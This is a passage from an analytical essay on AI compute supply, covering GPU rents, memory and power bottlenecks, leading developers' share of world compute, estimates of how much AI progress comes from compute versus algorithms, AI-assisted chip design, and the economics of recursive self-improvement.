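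Rental prices show whether AI compute as a whole is scarce. The rent for an old chip normally falls when better ones arrive, as the H100's did in 2025. But the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Every type of GPU was sold out for customers without a contract. Prices were still rising between August and October, when Amazon's rate for reserved blocks of H100 time went up 15% and the cloud company Runpod's listed price went up 21%, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services.

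It is impossible to tell from rents which link is limiting supply, because a chip that is already installed and powered becomes more valuable whether memory or power is holding back new ones. If power became the main limit, however, rents could stay high while memory prices fell, because companies would not buy chips they could not switch on.

### Whether electricity is becoming the bottleneck

SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, despite record profits, partly because investors worried that delays in building data centres could reduce AI spending. Bryant quotes analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect US data centres to be short of about a third of the electricity that the chips sold through 2028 would need. By the bottleneck rule, about a third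 of those chips would have no power unless companies found a way around the shortage.

Local opposition and permits cause some of the delays. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a press digest, reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a data centre that Oracle plans to use. Google had to stop work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term.

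Announced plans are a poor guide to future data center supply, since some developers announce sites that have neither permits nor funding. Even if half of the announced projects fail, the world could still build enough data centers for all the chips that chipmakers can supply. Chipmakers have not yet warned of lower sales, but they may not know how many data centers their customers will finish.

*AI infrastructure supply and demand*, a survey of disclosures by 42 companies published on a vendor's site, also puts electricity later, concluding that memory is the constraint now and electricity will be from 2027. Thirty of the companies reported a limit on supply. The survey's conclusion seems the best reading of the evidence in late 2026, because the memory shortage is visible in prices and contracts, while the case for a worldwide power shortage rests more on forecasts and individual delays.

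### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast despite shortages because they started with a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that together they used perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. They could grow faster than total supply by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

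Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the power capacity of the company's data centres, which OpenAI has disclosed. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably used. Anthropic discloses less, but according to an internal OpenAI memo it had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI thinks it had at least 1 million H100-equivalents.

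Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, but not all of them were running. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the two companies' 2.7 million made up 17% of those. If chips take two quarters, the total was 12 million and the two companies' share was 23%.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At these rates, a company's share of the total grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3). In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and both keep growing fourfold a year. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

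This result is very sensitive to the world's growth rate. Over the whole period since 2022, the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If it instead settles at 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of quarterly sales, the two companies run out of room much sooner:

| Growth of world compute per year | Time for a 20% share to double | Time to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
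| 3× | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 3.3× | 3.6 years | 8.4 years |

No company will acquire all of the world's compute, so a company whose share is rising will have to grow more slowly at some point before then. Long contracts already commit much of the world's compute to other customers, who may refuse to give it up or demand a high price. Google, Meta and xAI also want more. If the five largest developers together had 45% of the world's compute, and each quadrupled its compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would need all of it in less than three years.

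The starting share is uncertain too. Epoch AI calls its figures more tentative than its usual data. It assumes that OpenAI's disclosed capacity covers only computing equipment. If that capacity also covers cooling and other parts of the buildings, OpenAI's compute could be up to 30% lower. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add about a quarter to each company's total.

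Later evidence suggests the two companies have continued to gain share. Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. By November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that growth came from higher rents, so their compute has probably grown less than their spending.

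Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the supply chain's output. Quadrupling their compute every year would then require the whole industry to quadruple its output every year. Even if price-performance kept improving at its recent 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually (4 ÷ 1.49). If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers plausible, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

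Without that acceleration, the leading developers' compute would probably start growing more slowly within a few years. AI progress would continue, but shortages of memory or electricity would affect the most advanced AI systems more directly than they do now. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently get around a shortage by outbidding other users of compute, but that becomes harder as their share grows.

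## How much of AI progress depends on compute

If the leading developers' compute grows more slowly, the effect on AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. Developers also improve their models with better algorithms and data. Attempts to separate these contributions give very different answers, partly because some of the best ideas of the past decade help only when used with a lot of compute.

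### What ten times more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

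loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, work out the loss when a developer divides compute between model size and text in the best way:

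loss = 1.69 + (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^0.154

With 10²⁴ FLOP, the best choice is a model with about 41 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, which gives a loss of 1.91. With ten times as much compute, the best model is 2.8 times as large and trains on 3.5 times as much text, and the loss falls to 1.85. The total loss is only 3% lower, but the part above the irreducible loss is 30% smaller. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts that part by another 30%, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

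The exponent varies with the data and how the text is split into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their own small models, which means ten times more compute removed 19% of the reducible loss.

Small improvements in loss can produce large gains on tests. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Among the larger models of the major developers, the same increase in compute would raise that score only to 61%.

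If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. If the growth came only from better chips, which have recently improved by 49% a year, it would take almost six years.

### How to measure better algorithms

An algorithm is more efficient if a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability with it. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, researchers say it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the total gain, which is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

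*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, describes two ways to use existing models to estimate how quickly training becomes more compute-efficient. One is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute any model needed to reach it each year. Few models sit at any one level, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

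The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula and let each weight and each token become more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Many later forecasts took their figure of about 3× a year from this result.

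Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found that this method can give wrong estimates of how much data and algorithms each contribute, because companies with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms. In these data, it seems to underestimate the benefit of more text and so overestimate the benefit of better algorithms. Whitfill's first rough correction divides the growth rate by nine, which would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

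Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can change the algorithm and the data separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year.

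Newer estimates from existing models match or exceed the old one. The table includes two that Epoch AI collected, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It also includes one from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used a wider set of tests.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 (small experiments) | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
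| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (*Rosetta Stone*) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 (the essay author's best guess) | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 (overall best guess) | 20× | 2–200× |

The estimates do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's estimate includes improvements made after the first stage of training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Most also count better data as algorithmic progress. The ranges are so wide that the evidence supports "several times a year" better than any single number.

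### Ideas that work better with more compute

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient within a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped one component at a time for an older version.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
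|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | computes a unit's output from its inputs | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each layer's main step | keeps values in a workable range | 1.87× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | sets how much the weights change at each stage of training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | decides how to adjust each weight | 1.67× |

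When the team put four old components back at once, the model became 1.33 times less efficient, rather than the 3.55 times expected if the gains multiplied, as researchers usually assume. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T.

These inventions could not explain a factor of 22,000, so the team tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained models of different sizes and compared how fast the loss fell as compute increased. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one with the 2017 components. If the exponents were equal, the modern components would save the same proportion of compute at every scale. They are nearly equal, so the modern components help a small developer almost as much, proportionally, as a large one.

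The LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer, had an exponent of only 0.067. Its loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues call this a scale-dependent improvement. In their small experiments, the modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, they calculate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

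The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase the text at least as fast as the model. This "Chinchilla rebalancing" saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. The same formula gives a factor of about 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

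All the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier division between chips and spending, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for 16%. So 88% of the measured gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. An earlier version of the paper extended the calculation to 2025 and put the share at 91%.

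Some of the progress that people credit to ideas would therefore not have appeared without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all these inventions might have brought only a 20-fold gain. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

### How much would have happened without more compute

Some of that 88% of algorithmic progress would have happened if compute had stopped growing, because the transformer beats the LSTM even in small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares actual progress with progress at fixed compute. It uses the paper's earlier figures, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency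 would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, so about half of the progress would have remained.

These numbers come from tiny experiments. The LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 results extrapolate their trend across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case, but better-tuned LSTMs might have kept up with transformers for longer.

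The study may also have missed gains that grow with scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold improvement. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the advantage grew with compute. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other papers to estimate the gain from better data. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data produced most of the recent gain at small scale, although they think careful filtering may matter less for large models.

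A more basic objection is that researchers knew compute was growing and chose their projects accordingly. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked harder for ideas that work at a fixed scale and might have found more of them. Developers with few chips do seem to do this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites China's DeepSeek, which developed a more compact form of attention (the step where a transformer relates tokens to each other) and a more efficient training method. It also suggests that scarcity encourages developers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while companies planning enormous training runs prefer proven methods.

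This objection weakens the conclusion but probably does not overturn it. Even when compute was growing quickly, a method that cut training costs tenfold at every scale would have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI or Google. University researchers with few chips also had a strong reason to look for one. Tests by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such methods are hard to find, at least in model design.

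More compute can also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if researchers first tried the transformer today, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at current scale, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of the 1,000 a well-built one would achieve. In 2012 the difference would have been easy to miss. Growing compute may therefore have helped researchers find ideas as well as benefit from them, so it could account for more than half of AI progress.

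### Separating compute from algorithms at the frontier

Language-model loss is a poor guide to the most advanced systems because companies train them to write software and solve mathematical problems. Single tests are also of limited use, because models soon reach the top score. In their *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, set so that a model scores 50% on a test when the two are equal. The capability numbers make it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

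To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data, so any difference in capability within a generation must come from compute. On average, ten times more compute added 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units.

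The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year. Algorithms and data would have produced about 0.30 of this with no increase in compute, which leaves 0.25, or 45%, for compute. To produce that 0.25, training compute would have to grow 4.4-fold a year, which is in line with Epoch AI's independent 2024 estimate that frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

The uncertainty is very large. Llama 2 implies an efficiency gain of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 a gain of 20×, and the team could not explain the difference. Across the three generations, algorithms might contribute 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute's share could be as low as 9% or as high as 82%. The method also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. If an algorithm helps more at larger scales, the method counts the extra gain from running it on more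 chips as algorithmic progress.

Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role, attributing 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the best models in their first and last periods, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better algorithms mattered more for small models, and the compute that the major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

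That share is probably too high for current systems. The study excludes reasoning models, which account for much of the recent progress. It also relies on outside guesses of training compute for models whose developers haven't disclosed it, and puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution would shrink by about a quarter but would still be the largest. Mertens and colleagues found that it also remained the largest when they left out the guessed figures.

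### Experiments, reinforcement learning and inference

These estimates compare models by the compute used to train them, but developers use far more compute for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers have to test ideas at large scale to find out which ones fail there.

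Better algorithms therefore depend partly on chips. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so counting only final training, all of its improvement came from algorithms and data. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Competitors can copy a successful method without repeating all the failed experiments, which helps explain how Chinese developers have built strong models with fewer chips.

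Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of AI's improvement comes after pre-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models trained this way did as well on some science and mathematics tests as older models with about ten times more training compute.

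Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model that never solves a task has no success to learn from, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured how the benefit changes with compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before its essay although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. That data includes tasks for reinforcement learning, and making them may depend more on human work than on chips.

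More compute at inference also helps. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they used on any task in training. Better chips make this extra compute cheaper. None of the estimates above measures how much inference compute adds to progress.

### How hardware selects ideas

The design of available chips also affects which algorithms succeed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the basic methods by the 1980s, but those methods became dominant only once graphics chips made them fast enough.

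The transformer had a similar advantage. An LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Gundlach and colleagues compare the two by the number of operations, so their factor of 352 does not include this speed advantage. They also leave out FlashAttention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations around a GPU's memory, because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

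Chip designers now build their products for transformers, which makes it harder for a different kind of model to compete. The overall effect on the pace of AI progress is unclear, because specialised chips make the current approach cheaper, but a better approach that runs badly on them might go unnoticed for years.

### What share of progress to credit to hardware

A rough estimate of compute's share of AI progress can assume that frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, as the scaling laws suggest. The share then depends on how fast algorithms and data improve, and on how much of that improvement itself needs growing compute. The last column of the table assumes that half of the improvement does, as in Forethought's calculation.

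| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share if better algorithms do not need growing compute | Compute's share if half of their gain does |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 68% | 84% |
| 3× | 58% | 79% |
| 6× | 46% | 73% |
| 10× | 40% | 70% |

A reasonable estimate is that 40 to 80% of AI progress depends on compute. The share is near 40% if algorithmic progress was very fast and would have happened without additional chips, and near 80% if it was slower and depended heavily on them. Counting the compute that developers use for experiments would raise these figures. If training compute is now growing more slowly than 4.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's observation suggests, the direct contribution of training is lower.

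Better chips account for only part of this share, because developers also get more compute by spending more and by taking a larger part of the world's supply. If chips improve by 49% a year, they account for about 27% of a 4.5-fold annual increase in training compute, or 43% of the slower growth in the world's purchases of compute. On these assumptions, better chips have contributed between a tenth and a third of recent AI progress.

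## AI that improves chips, and chip shortages that slow AI

Better chips have helped developers build better AI, and AI systems now help engineers design chips and write AI software. When AI speeds up its own development, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. If each improvement brought the next one sooner, this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. Better chips could help drive such an explosion, and a chip shortage could prevent it.

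### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI progress. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

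The software loop is the fastest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and developers can test some changes to an existing model within a day. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks if it needs no new equipment, but the first few chips add little to the world's computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimated that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already existed. At the pace of 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled, it would take about eight months. Engineers also have to design the chip first, so one turn of the chip design loop takes a year or more. Building new factories takes years.

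| Loop | Time for one turn | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | days to months | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | a year or more | about 65% | about 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these chances and limits very rough, and the chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rate the slowest loop as the most likely to sustain itself because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, whereas software progress depends on new ideas, which may run out. They still expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can generate the training data themselves, while much of the knowledge in chip research passes between specialists and never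 reaches those companies.

### What AI has done in chip design

Several years ago, Google began using an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the blocks of circuitry on its chips. Good placement shortens the wires between blocks, which saves time and energy. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPUs, and the system arranged more of the chip each time.

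A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt AlphaChip's method in 2023 and found that older automated methods generally did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip learns from earlier layouts.

Google's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well in automatic tests. In 2025 it found improvements that cut the time to train a large language model by 1%, a result cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described it as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Google had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits into those chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months.

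Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom, is the most advanced AI chip whose designers have reported substantial help from AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models sped up parts of the design, and that the team took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months.

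In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months to tape-out because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. That would put tape-out in late 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip at the end of 2026, about two and a half years after the project began. Even a very fast design phase is therefore followed by about a year of manufacturing, testing and preparation.

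In OpenAI's tests, its Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this advantage came from AI. When OpenAI announced the chip, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* said it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. OpenAI has since said that AI improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing performance into the chip.

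The gain from AI is clearer in chip software. Engineers write small programs called kernels to run each step of a model efficiently on a chip. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than ones written by human experts.

Start-ups have given AI more of the design work but have not yet manufactured the resulting chips. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification for an AI chip called Redwood and that AI had designed and checked the rest in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls it a prototype. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that an AI-designed CPU did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple type of processor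 in tests before manufacture. Without AI tuning of the test programs, the figure was 3.83.

AI will probably do more chip design soon. OpenAI and Synopsys are building a model that will operate chip-design software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). But most real chip designs stay inside chip companies, and Huxiu considers this lack of data one of the main obstacles.

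These cases show that AI can save months of engineering work, but not how much it has added to the yearly improvement in chips. Faster design doesn't necessarily bring new generations more often, because companies work on several at once, but it does let engineers design a chip for more recent AI models.

### Whether chip research would keep paying off

A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses chips as an example. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into research.

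The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. If chip performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while the 18-fold increase in research was only about four doublings. Each doubling of research so produced roughly five doublings of performance, which matches the figure Davidson and colleagues use. If AI did the research, doubling the research effort would improve chips enough to run far more than twice as many AI researchers.

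The figure of five is probably too high for AI, because past research also used more laboratories and equipment, which AI cannot replace just by thinking. Progress may also slow as chips approach physical limits. Thorstad's example shows that chip research has become more expensive, but not that an AI-driven loop would die out.

### What would happen without new chips

Suppose AI could do everything a human AI researcher does, but the world's stock of chips stopped growing. Developers could still run more and more AI researchers, because better algorithms would reduce the computing power each one needs. But these researchers would also need chips to run realistic tests of their ideas.

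The outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. More researchers could plan experiments more carefully, pick the most promising ones and learn more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu describe this trade-off with a standard formula from economics. If compute and researchers' labour have equal weight, it is:

research effort = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

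The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute stays the same.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 1.998× | 32× | 266× |

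If σ is 0.5, research effort can never double, no matter how many AI researchers there are, but if σ is above 1, it can grow without limit.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The more the companies increased their compute per employee in response, the easier it must be to substitute compute for employees. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, so a lack of chips would not stop the software loop.

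In a second version, they measured compute by the number of full-scale experiments it could support, because a realistic test of a new training method may need more compute as leading models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless developers can also run more experiments.

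The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was about nine times training compute. A constant error would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. They also had to guess many salaries and which chips each company used. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave a σ below 1 (0.89).

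*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds mixed evidence on compute. It cites estimates that doubling research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of progress in three areas of AI, so diminishing returns alone would probably not stop the software loop. But the loop would stall if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs.

How much chip shortages slow AI progress depends heavily on whether small experiments are enough. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 suggests that they often aren't, because many ideas that looked good at small scale failed at large scale. But AI systems might become better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which would allow more useful experiments on the same chips.

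A fixed stock of chips would probably not prevent an initial speed-up. Even if σ is only 0.5, ten times as much labour would raise research effort by 80%. But at that value the chip shortage would soon stop further growth, and the evidence does not rule out a value that low.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a method that does not require an estimate of σ. They ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort today, whatever the formula behind it. The software loop then has three links. The strength of each link is its elasticity: if a 1% larger input makes the output 2% larger, the elasticity is 2. AI progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in the human workforce or compute, if the product of the three is greater than 1:

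return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the *Rosetta Stone* study. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5 for the last link. If better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 ECI points.

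The middle link is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. One extra ECI point, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the threshold.

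### One pass round the loop

Suppose a developer permanently raises its research effort by 10%. Because the return to research is 1, its algorithms eventually become 10% more efficient than they would have been. This adds about 0.6 points to its models' ECI score. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, the better models increase research effort by another 5.5%, which improves the algorithms again.

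| Pass | Extra research effort at 9% per point | Extra research effort at 20% per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 17% |

At 9% per point, each pass adds a little over half as much as the one before, and the original 10% grows to about 24% in total. In that case, AI amplifies human research but does not replace the need for more of it. At 20% per point, each pass adds more than the last, so the loop sustains itself. Even then, each pass would take months, because it takes at least as long as training a new model.

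The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. If efficiency grew sixfold a year while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 9%, the same as the observed figure. At tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold would be about 7%, below the observed figure, so the loop would already sustain itself. At the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han found in small experiments, it would be about 37%.

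But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold gain also applies to people's work, which is only part of research. If that work makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in it raises the total by about 60%, or 3% per ECI point, which is below the threshold at any of these rates.

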